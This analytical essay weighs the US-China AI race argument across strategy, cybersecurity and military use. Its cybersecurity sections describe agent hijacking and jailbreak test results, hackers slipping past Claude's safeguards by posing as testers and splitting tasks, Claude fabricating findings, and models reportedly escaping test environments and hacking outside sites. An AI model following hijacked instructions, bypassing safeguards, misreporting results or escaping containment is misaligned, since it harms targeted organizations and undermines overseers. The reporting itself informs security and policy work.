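Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They compare the power a country would have over others if it alone had superintelligence to the power the Spanish conquistadors had over the Aztecs. They still oppose a Manhattan Project for AI, because they expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close to success.

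The argument also takes for granted that the winning country can control its superintelligence, since otherwise neither country has won.

### What three months would be worth

Suppose the United States automates AI research three months before China does, and automation makes progress ten times faster. By the time China reaches the same point, the United States would be ahead by thirty months of progress at the old pace. A three-month lead, which used to be minor, would then be as large as the difference between models once released two and a half years apart.

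The example assumes that the speed-up comes all at once, that China receives no help in reaching the same point, and that ten times as much research produces ten times as much progress. The tenfold figure has some support among AI experts. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, in which more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks.

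What happens next depends on how hard further progress is. The table shows the American lead under three assumptions about that difficulty, if China automates three months later and then follows exactly the same path. The lead is measured in steps, where one step is the progress made in three months of research at the old pace.

| Months since the United States automated research | Every step takes the same amount of research | Each step takes twice as much research as the last | Steps are equal, but research speed doubles every three months |
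|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 3.4 | 10 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.9 | 20 |
| 12 | 10 | 0.3 | 80 |

If each step is harder than the last, China nearly catches up in capability within a year. If research keeps getting faster, the American lead in capability becomes immense. In every column, China stays three months behind because it reaches each American level three months after the Americans did. The second premise is ambiguous, since the gap in capability may grow while the delay stays the same. In that case, the outcome depends on what the leader could accomplish in three months.

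The delay itself would grow if China's research sped up less than America's, which could easily happen because automated researchers need compute. If China had only enough chips for a fivefold speed-up, it would fall further behind every month, even with models as good as the American ones. America's advantage in chips might therefore matter much more after research was automated than it does now. This is probably the best reason to think a small lead could grow.

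Arbel and Tokson expect progress to get harder as returns diminish. They note that AI models have improved roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the resources used to build them. If a tenfold increase in compute produces one unit of improvement, the next unit takes another tenfold increase, or a hundred times the original amount. They also expect progress to run into shortages of hardware, electricity and industrial capacity, some of which China is well placed to overcome. They think a rival would soon catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves.

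Proponents reply that automated researchers could find better algorithms and design better chips, so past returns to compute are a poor guide to the future. This is untested, because no country has yet replaced its AI researchers with automated ones. But earlier forecasts of runaway leads have a poor record. An Anthropic pitch to investors quoted by Amadori and colleagues predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. At the end of 2026, Moonshot was about three months behind the best public models. Anthropic may still be right about later years, but its prediction is not evidence that a runaway lead has begun.

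### Whether China could copy or steal its way back

AI knowledge has spread quickly so far. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI then used it to overtake Google. After DeepSeek released R1, Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how it had done so well. DeepSeek had itself built smaller versions of R1 on Meta's open Llama models. Arbel and Tokson conclude from cases like these that racing ahead can help a competitor advance too.

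Their best example is OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. OpenAI said little about its methods, but this secrecy didn't help much once o1 was on sale. The release showed everyone that the approach worked, which had been expensive to find out, so competitors such as DeepSeek could then spend their money on a method they knew would succeed.

But a company that had automated its research might sell nothing. It could keep its best system inside its own data centers and use it only to build the next one. Competitors couldn't distill a model they had no access to, and might not even know it existed. Evidence from products on the market is therefore less relevant to this case than Arbel and Tokson suggest.

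Spies could still learn about an automated researcher. Arbel and Tokson consider private, networked data centers easier targets than the sites where governments keep nuclear secrets, and they note that intruders have already stolen information from at least one major AI company. Stealing the model would close China's gap in algorithms much faster than its gap in compute, because China would still need the chips to run thousands of copies.

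Chinese developers also make their own discoveries. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told a House committee in April 2026 that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and does not fully explain China's progress. Chan pointed to original research that American specialists respect. Better security in American laboratories would therefore lengthen the American lead but not make it permanent.

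The atomic bomb is the usual precedent. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) points out that the American monopoly lasted only from 1945 to 1949, even though the United States guarded the secret closely. Many of the people who built the bomb had expected a lasting advantage. A believer in decisive advantage can answer that an AI system, unlike an atomic bomb, might design its successor. A four-year lead would also be very long if progress sped up tenfold.

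The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to stop the Soviet program. A government with a similar lead in AI would also have to choose whether to use it to stop its rivals, and might have only months to decide. Drexel doubts that either country will get far enough ahead to dominate, but he still calls the Manhattan Project indispensable because an enemy getting the bomb first would have been a catastrophe. A country can have good reason to want a lead even if it expects the lead to be temporary.

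### Nuclear weapons and the danger of a preventive attack

To gain lasting dominance, the United States or China would have to overcome the other's nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner believes that superintelligence would make this possible. Better sensors might find the submarines and mobile launchers that a country hides so that it can retaliate after an attack, and masses of cheap interceptors might shoot down any surviving missiles it launched.

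According to Rendall and colleagues, Stanford political scientist James Fearon argues that attempts to defeat a nuclear arsenal with AI could be stopped by countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Arbel and Tokson add that many Chinese nuclear systems aren't connected to networks, so hackers can't easily disable them. Sheehan told Thompson that when people describe AI defeating a nuclear arsenal, nuclear security specialists have "a very hard time getting behind that idea."

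The attacker has to be almost perfect. Suppose a country has 200 missiles that can reach its enemy's cities. A surprise attack that destroys 95% of them leaves ten, and a defense that stops 90% of those lets one through. One warhead on a large city could kill hundreds of thousands of people. The attacker would also have to know beforehand that its attack and defense would work together against a real enemy, which it could never have tested. An AI system might design both very well and still be unable to assure its government that they would work.

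Fearon and other skeptics also doubt that brilliant ideas would turn into power so quickly. Someone has to buy the parts, build the weapons and train people to use them. Graylin reports that security accreditation alone can take the American military more than 12 months, which is longer than most estimates of the lead. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to shorten the process, but even he writes that older militaries would be outclassed "within a matter of years". A three-month lead would be too short for that. Cyberattacks need no factories, so they are the most likely way to use a short lead, but they would not end the contest if the enemy's missiles still worked.

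Nuclear weapons protect a country against conquest much better than against decline. A country with a superintelligent economy could leave its rival poorer, dependent on foreign technology and unable to influence events abroad, without attacking it. China could threaten nuclear war over an invasion, but not very credibly over lost export markets. Arbel and Tokson also accept that superintelligence might bring insights that no human could foresee or counter, which makes any confident claim about deterrence a little uncertain.

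A country that believes the winner would gain a decisive advantage has a reason to act before its rival finishes. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo warns that either Washington or Beijing might consider using cyberattacks or bombs against the data centers that train the other's best models. Beijing might also move against Taiwan, which makes the chips, if it thought American companies were close to AGI. In their paper *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that this danger makes the case for racing inconsistent. The race seems necessary if superintelligence would let one country dominate the others, but the others would then have strong reason to stop that country by force, which makes racing extremely dangerous.

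The nuclear weapons that limit the winner's power would also make such an attack less likely, because bombing a data center in Virginia or Inner Mongolia means attacking a nuclear power on its own soil. Triolo agrees with critics that stories about an AI race tend to make leaders far too casual about this risk. Covert sabotage is easier to imagine. Malicious code, for example, could ruin a training run while looking like an ordinary fault. It might delay a project by months, enough to erase a lead of similar length.

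Aschenbrenner's solution is for the United States to get so far ahead that China gives up. America would then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for limits on Chinese AI. He hopes this would avoid "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage. The offer would be very hard to time. Inspectors can count aircraft and missiles, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI is hard to count and its abilities are hard to measure. If China could not see how far behind it was, it would have no reason to accept the deal. If it saw the American lead growing but not yet secure, it might decide that this was its last chance to act.

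### A race that people create by believing in it

Two governments can end up racing even if there is no finish line, if each thinks the other is running towards one. Arbel and Tokson call this a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, so both arm and neither is safer. An American program to reach AGI before China would look to Beijing like an attempt to dominate China, and Beijing's response would then seem to confirm American fears.

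Game theory can show how much the choice to race depends on what governments believe. Suppose the United States and China each choose between racing and holding back, which means developing AI slowly enough to test it. The numbers below are invented and show how good each outcome is, first for the United States and then for China.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
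| **The United States races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each government does best by racing if it expects the other to race, and by holding back if it expects the other to hold back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only hares alone. The United States should hold back only if it thinks the chance that China will do the same is greater than two-thirds. Two governments could therefore both prefer mutual restraint and still race, because neither is confident enough that the other will hold back.

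Now suppose that racing while the other side holds back brings a decisive strategic advantage, so that its value rises from 3 to 6. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other side does. Both governments race and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone can't solve it, so the governments would need an agreement they could check and enforce. They would race even if the advantage were imaginary, as long as they believed in it.

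Experts disagree about which game the two countries are playing. Sheehan thinks the prisoner's dilemma is real but doubts that either country could gain a decisive advantage. Graylin thinks the stag hunt fits business better and the prisoner's dilemma fits national security better, and he adds that the countries play repeatedly and can watch each other's moves. Repetition makes restraint easier because a country that cheats can expect retaliation later. It helps much less if one side believes a decisive advantage is possible, because that side then thinks a single move could end the game.

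American talk of a race is not the only source of the competition. In 2017, five years before the broad American chip controls, China's State Council set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Since then, American policy has clearly affected Chinese policy on chips. The new Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to make the country technologically self-reliant, according to Trivium China, and Huawei is trying to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China. It is harder to show that American rhetoric pushed Beijing towards AGI. Qian attributes the interest in AGI mainly to Chinese scientists, who had their own theories about it and presented their research as a contribution to the government's economic goals. One of them, Zheng Nanning, briefed the Politburo in April 2025.

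Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and that the United States should avoid provoking it into trying. A supporter of the race framing could reply that Chinese companies are already working on self-improving AI, and that the United States would lose time if it waited for the Chinese Communist Party to announce its intentions. Both concerns are reasonable, and Washington could partly address both by keeping its lead in compute without declaring that it seeks dominance.

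The American and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's record of the meeting adds little detail, as jacquesthibs notes, so neither side has much yet to check the other's compliance against.

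## The cybersecurity argument

American officials worry that China will be first to build a model that excels at finding and exploiting software flaws, and will use it before anyone fixes them. A lead of a few months is too short to rebuild an army around a new technology, but it might be long enough to break into thousands of computers. Officials also worry about American companies that build Chinese models into their own software, because attackers may find those models easier to trick. Unlike the first risk, this one could exist even if China's models stayed behind, since companies often choose them because they are cheap.

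### If China had built Mythos first

All large programs contain mistakes, and some let an outsider read private data or take control of the machine. Security specialists call such a mistake a vulnerability, and a technique for using it an exploit. Serious attacks often chain several vulnerabilities together, such as one to get into a web browser and another to get from there into the rest of the computer. This work takes skill, and Claude Mythos Preview can do it without human help.

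Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had reached this level first, the CCP would have had first access to the model and could have used it to "further penetrate critical American infrastructure". This argument requires that a Chinese developer be able to get there first and that the CCP get the model before anyone else. The model must also let Chinese hackers do more than they already can, and security flaws must stay unpatched long enough for the hackers to exploit them with it.

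China was not close to reaching that level first in April 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that even in June, the best open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind. Anthropic's example is therefore a warning about future models, which the company expects to be far more capable.

The Party could probably get such a model early, because a Chinese company would find it hard to refuse. But Chinese developers often publish their models' weights. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 24, 2026, according to Maier, and published the weights eleven days later, so American defenders could then use it too. To keep a long exclusive advantage, Beijing would have to order the developer to keep the model secret. Beijing might well do so, since Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of what attackers could do with it.

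Chinese hackers already break into American networks, and experts disagree about how much more a model like Mythos would let them do. Skeptics cited in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of hacking tests and that its launch caused no catastrophe. But OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 with safeguards and could monitor how customers used it. A spy agency with its own copy would face neither the safeguards nor the monitoring, and successful espionage is rarely reported in the news.

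VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) lists 442 published vulnerabilities that Anthropic had helped to find, only two of which attackers had exploited. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, thinks this casts doubt on Anthropic's warnings of danger. But Anthropic reports the flaws it finds to people who can fix them, so attackers should get little use from them. A spy agency with the same model would report nothing, and it wouldn't need thousands of flaws. Tsarfaty and Begam's *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (2026), written for Microsoft, found that real attacks concentrate on a small number of high-impact vulnerabilities.

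### Finding flaws faster than people repair them

If an American company has the better model first, defenders can look for the flaws that a Chinese model would find later. But finding a flaw protects users only after someone confirms that it is real and writes a fix, and the users install it.

The developers of the web browser Firefox managed this well. With access to Mythos Preview, they fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic, and almost 20 times as many as in an average month of that year. Firefox has a professional security team, and most copies update automatically.

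Much other software depends on a few volunteers. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organizations access to its strongest models. It also searches open-source software itself and reports flaws to the maintainers. By November 2, 2026, it had counted 37,966 possible flaws and reported 5,087 of them to 680 projects. Maintainers had published fixes for 629, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of Anthropic's data. That is about 12% of the flaws reported and less than 2% of the possible flaws counted.

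VulnCheck counts fewer repairs, 217, because it includes only the flaws that Anthropic's public register marks as fixed. Neither figure includes repairs that Microsoft, Cisco and other partners make quietly to their own products, so the true total is probably much higher. Still, the backlog is growing. Between September 8 and November 2, Anthropic added 11,813 findings, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15.

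Much of the delay comes from checking. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000. It also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that had asked for them, leaving the maintainers to check them. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, analyzed 34 reports from Anthropic. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor.

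The number of findings in the register marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. VulnCheck thinks this is because other people are finding and fixing the same flaws first, though some may be flaws that Anthropic recorded twice. If independent searchers do keep finding the same flaws, that is good news for defenders, because each repair probably removes a flaw that an attacker would also have found. If every model found different flaws, a head start would help defenders much less.

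Users can also be slow to install repairs. The credit rating company Moody's found that flaws known to be under attack took a median of 87 days to patch (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). Attackers are much quicker. Of the 332 exploited vulnerabilities covered in CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026), 36% were attacked within a day of their publication and another 49% within a month. Publishing a repair can also help attackers, because it shows where the flaw was.

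Suppose American defenders get a model six months before any attacker has one as good. They take two months to find and confirm a flaw and another month to write a patch, and half of users install it over the next three months. The other half are still exposed when the attackers get their model. With a four-month lead, most users would still be exposed.

Anthropic proposes lengthening the lead through tighter rules on chips and distillation. It thinks these could put the United States 12 to 24 months ahead, which would leave far more time for repairs. But in this example, confirming and repairing flaws two months faster would help defenders just as much as a lead two months longer. Faster repairs would also protect them from criminals who don't use AI.

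American intelligence agencies use unrepaired security flaws to spy, so the US government doesn't want every flaw repaired. One Chinese cybersecurity analyst, quoted by Anthropic, saw Mythos Preview as a weapon, writing that "the other side has suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun".

### How Kimi did in the hacking tests

In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, shortly before its weights were released. One of the tests was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and measures how far the model gets toward a working exploit. Crashing the program is an early step. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target.

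Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. According to CAISI (2026), K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the best American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

The other test, The Last Ones, is a cyber range, a simulated network for models to attack. It has about 20 machines, and the full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The two most reliable American models did so in six and seven. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so their results show what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

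The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible reason for K3's weakness. If Moonshot trained K3 partly on Claude's answers, K3 would have missed the hacking skills that Anthropic's filters keep out of those answers. This is only a hypothesis, but if it is right, safeguards on American models also hold back developers who train on those models' answers.

A separate test by the security company Irregular suggested that K3 is somewhat closer to the best closed models. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on one of the company's tests of long attacks. Closed models began to solve parts of it in early 2026, and K3 has now done so too. Irregular still found the best closed models more reliable than K3 over long operations.

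By December the comparison had changed. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) covers three new ranges with stronger security. Mythos 5 is no longer Anthropic's best model, but it was at the frontier when Anthropic released it in June.

The easiest of the new ranges, Doing Life, is a small company network with antivirus software on every machine. The model starts inside the network and has to complete 23 steps. In Doing Life Advanced, it starts outside with no passwords, and its only way in is a website the testers deliberately left vulnerable. The hardest range, Zero Energy, has no planted weakness and no known way in, according to Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*.

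| Test | Kimi | American models |
|---|---|---|
| July: ExploitBench score | 32.2% (K3) | 76.2% on average |
| July: arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 (K3) | 20 of 41 on average |
| July: The Last Ones, average step reached | 17 of 32 (K3) | 28.5 of 32 |
| December: Doing Life, complete attacks | 3 of 10 (K3.1 Pro) | 2 of 10 (Mythos 5) |
| December: Doing Life Advanced, complete attacks | 1 of 10 (K3.1 Pro) | none (Mythos 5) |
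| December: Zero Energy, complete attacks | 0 of 12 (K3.1 Pro) | 0 of 12 (Mythos 5) |

Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, because a model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Their average progress on Doing Life was also nearly the same: step 20 for K3.1 Pro and step 19 for Mythos 5. Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42. An attacker would also pay for failed attempts, so if those cost about the same, a complete attack on Doing Life would cost around $140, which a criminal gang could easily afford.

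The December tests also didn't cover the skills on which K3 had done worst. AISI didn't test how well K3.1 Pro writes exploits, the ability that Moonshot had deliberately reduced. K3.1 Pro may therefore match Mythos 5 at getting through a network with known weaknesses but still be much worse at finding and exploiting new ones. Anthropic's example depends on finding new ones, so the December result doesn't show that China has caught up in the way that worries Anthropic most.

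K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and AISI thinks the gap between open and closed models has broadly held. Anyone, including a criminal, can now download a model that attacks ordinary company networks as well as Mythos 5 does, and China did not have to overtake the United States for this to happen. This weakens the idea that the main danger is China developing such capabilities first. The American lead now mainly gives defenders advance notice, which helps only those who act on it. Supporters of the race framing can fairly reply that without a lead there would be no notice.

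### Chinese models inside American software

A company that uses a model as an agent lets it read messages, open web pages and run programs on the company's behalf. Attackers can hide instructions in an email or web page, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user's. Security researchers call this agent hijacking.

In September 2025, CAISI published tests comparing three DeepSeek models with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole users' login details.

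A company can't tell from the ratio alone how much danger it is in. R1-0528 would have followed 12% of the malicious instructions if the American models had followed 1%, and 96% if they had followed 8%.

CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. With it, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This is less of a problem than hijacking for a company that uses DeepSeek only internally, because its staff are not usually trying to misuse the model. It is a bigger problem for everyone else, since a model that is easy to jailbreak can help attackers anywhere.

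Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The results suited the administration, but it would be hard to produce differences this large just by choosing convenient tests. A developer that put little work into security could get the same results without meaning any harm, so they are not evidence of sabotage.

The hijacking result is now more than a year old, and DeepSeek has replaced the models involved. CAISI later evaluated how well Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking could hack. It scored 50.5% on one test, CVE-Bench, compared with 36.7% for DeepSeek's V3.1 and 65.6% for GPT-5. A model's hacking skill doesn't show how easily someone could hijack it, so the twelvefold figure is weak evidence about the Chinese models that companies use today.

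Recent evidence on refusals is stronger. In an independent April 2026 assessment cited by Anthropic, Kimi K2.5 was far less likely than American models to refuse requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. UK AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks but complied after a few more attempts. K3.1 Pro refused none of the institute's tasks in December. Chinese developers have improved their models' abilities much faster than the models' willingness to refuse harmful requests.

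Any company can reduce the risk of hijacking by testing a model before buying it and by limiting what its agents may open, send or run without a person's approval. Attackers sometimes hijack agents built on American models too, so banning only Chinese models would miss part of the problem. Such a ban would also make little sense for a Chinese model that passed the tests. Political slant in a model's answers is a separate concern that better security wouldn't remove.

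### Chinese hackers with an American model

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered a group of hackers using Claude to attack roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. According to the company's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a few of the attacks succeeded.

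The hackers told Claude that they worked for security companies and were running defensive tests. They also split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless by themselves. Claude then scanned the targets, found vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, and searched the stolen data for anything valuable, mostly with hacking tools that anyone can download. In one example, it worked on a break-in for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the plan. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. But Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check everything.

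America's lead did not protect the targets, because the attackers were using an American model, Claude. They presumably chose it because they thought it was better for the job than the Chinese models available then.

But Claude is a closed model, so Anthropic could see what the hackers were doing. Over the next ten days it banned their accounts and warned the organizations affected. If the hackers had been running downloaded weights on their own computers, no developer could have noticed or stopped them. One can therefore argue that the world is safer when hackers have to go to a closely monitored American company for the best tools. This argument has weakened since Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, because hackers can now have complete privacy if they accept a model a few months behind the best.

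Anthropic is the only source for most of this account, and it can see only how people use Claude. It concludes from the episode that companies should use AI to defend themselves, and it has a commercial interest in that advice.

### American models that broke out of their tests

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reported that their models had escaped from test environments. Some of the models also hacked outside organizations, including the model-sharing website Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). These break-ins came from American companies' own tests and did not involve China.

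Kimi K3 also got out of an AISI test environment, according to Frontier Security, an American security company, but it didn't try to break into anyone else's systems. Yaron Singer, the company's chief executive, said K3 lacked the necessary guardrails and called it "a very good hacking model". K3's escape was less harmful than those of the American models, perhaps partly because K3 was a weaker hacker.

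The country with the best hacking models is also the first to face the consequences when such models escape their developers' control. Bessent feared that China or some non-state group might be ahead. An American lead addresses that fear, but it doesn't stop an American model from attacking a company by accident. To prevent such accidents, developers need secure test environments, especially as their models improve.

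### When attackers and defenders have the same model

Both attackers and defenders can use an open-weight model. A hospital, for example, can use K3.1 Pro to search its own systems for vulnerabilities in private. Security teams outside the United States may have few alternatives, because in June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Open models can also be far cheaper. A long run on one of AISI's cyber ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the cheaper models did not always get as far.

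Attackers and defenders don't benefit equally, however. An attacker needs only one way in and can keep trying, while defenders have to close every opening. But defenders can examine their software before they release it, and one fix can protect millions of computers that update themselves. A good open model should therefore help browser makers and large cloud companies, but it is likely to hurt organizations that take months to install fixes, or that rely on old equipment whose manufacturer no longer issues fixes for it.

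Ordinary precautions still work against models as strong as K3.1 Pro. It failed in all 12 attempts on the Zero Energy network, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models got through in every run they completed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed ones during 2027, so defenders have about a year at most to prepare.

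## The military argument

Supporters of the military argument think a lead in AI models would carry over into war. They expect frontier models to make armed forces better at planning, analyzing intelligence, choosing targets and controlling drones. An army needs more than a hacker does to use AI, including sensors, weapons, communications and trained people. But if armed forces can also put new models to use quickly, the country with the better models has an advantage in a war.

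The war American officials worry about most is one over Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. To invade, the PLA would have to carry troops across the strait while finding and holding off American ships and submarines, and American forces would be searching for the invasion fleet. Whichever side found the other's ships first could do enormous damage in a few days, so software that speeds up the search might matter a great deal.

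Anthropic also expects frontier models to speed up research in semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials, so that a lead in AI would produce a lead in other military technologies. That second lead would take longer to develop, because laboratories still have to run experiments and factories still have to make the products.

### The PLA's plan for "intelligentized" warfare

Chinese leaders describe the modernization of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) as a move from mechanization, which gave it modern machinery, to informatization, which connected its forces through networks and data, and then to "intelligentization", which adds AI. The PLA is still working on the last two together. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains the thinking behind this.

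PLA doctrine treats information as the decisive element in modern war. Under its theory of "system destruction warfare", the PLA would try to paralyze an enemy by striking the sensors, communications and command posts that coordinate the enemy's forces, instead of destroying those forces unit by unit. Under a related concept, "multi-domain precision warfare", it would use AI to find the weak points in these systems. American officers have long had a similar idea, the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). A force that completes this loop faster than its enemy keeps changing the situation before the enemy can respond.

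China also has a more specific reason to want AI advice. According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA lacks confidence in its officers' judgment and hopes that software which recommends decisions will make up for this.

### What the PLA has requested, tested and used

Much of the public evidence comes from a website where PLA units invite companies to bid for work. Probasco and colleagues drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others wanted to recognize submarines from sonar recordings, track satellites or build a library of deepfakes. The projects look like experiments, since most had small budgets, many had deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system.

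The CSET researchers can't tell which requests led to anything that worked. They give no references for individual requests, because the documents are sensitive and no longer online, so outsiders can't easily check them. Most of the requests predate DeepSeek's R1 model, and many are for image recognition or combining sensor data, which don't require a chatbot.

Procurement requests from 2025 are more relevant to frontier AI. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. The procurement website carries about 25,000 notices a day, or roughly 4.5 million over six months, though army notices cover far more than software. A Reuters investigation reprinted in the Taipei Times (2025) found a dozen tenders that named DeepSeek and one that named Alibaba's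 Qwen.

In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that the PLA was buying commercial Chinese AI, including DeepSeek models "deployed to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles" and to support offensive hacking. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, published the month before by McFaul and Bresnick, describes two requests that closely match this. One was for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. The other, from a unit in Anhui province, was for a cyber range to train on that would work with DeepSeek and other models and include "intelligent attack" functions.

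If Anthropic's claim is based on these requests, "deployed" is too strong. McFaul and Bresnick warn that their documents don't support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted, but they also write that it "is deploying those models for military use cases".

*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is more careful and describes the PLA as experimenting. But it also says that CSET's data show "increasing adoption", with some parts of the military beginning to use Chinese models for intelligence work. The intelligence claim appears to come from the security company Recorded Future (2025), whose analysts wrote that this was "likely" happening, a qualifier Remler omits.

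Remler reports that 70% of the suppliers that won AI contracts from the PLA in 2023 and 2024 were nontraditional vendors that reported no state ownership. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* identified 1,560 winners in 2,857 award notices, but its detailed analysis covers only the 338 that won more than once, according to Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China’s Army to Rival the US*. The 70% may therefore apply only to them. Even so, an award is better evidence than a request because it shows that the PLA chose a supplier. Private companies do a good deal of AI work for the Chinese military.

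There is less evidence that any of these systems work. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that can carry out support tasks autonomously at 50 kilometers an hour. Norinco has not explained what DeepSeek does in it. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. That is more than 200 scenarios a second, so ordinary simulation software probably did most of the assessment. At the reported rate, human planners would have had only about 17 seconds per scenario, barely enough time to read it.

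| Stage | Examples | What outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | DeepSeek-based control of unmanned vehicles; the Anhui cyber range; translation, flight path analysis and image comparison; robot dogs that scout together | The PLA wanted them, but not whether it received them |
| Shown or tested | Norinco's P60; the Xi'an planning system; trials of other DeepSeek tools | Mostly what the makers and researchers report |
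| Bought or in use | AI hardware from the company 100 Trust; DeepSeek as a research aid for a team that designs military aircraft | Purchases and office work, not use in combat |

Intelligence analysis probably belongs in the last row too. Recorded Future thinks the PLA very likely adopted DeepSeek's models quickly in early 2025. Analysts can use such a model at their desks without anyone building new equipment, and the PLA would have good reason to keep this secret. No public evidence shows that a Chinese combat unit depends on a commercial language model, but given the secrecy, that is only weak evidence that none does. Cheung and Lau call adoption "nascent".

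### "Speed wins"

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has made a similar case for American forces. On January 9, 2026, he signed an AI Acceleration Strategy for the Pentagon. Arbel and Tokson quote him as saying that military AI will be a race and "therefore speed wins". He also said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where AI doesn't reliably do what people intend.

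Hegseth ordered the armed forces to build AI into various military systems and merged overlapping innovation offices. But The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* criticizes cuts to the agencies and budgets that would carry out the strategy. The Pentagon had also aimed to field thousands of autonomous drones by the end of 2025, partly to offset China's larger numbers.

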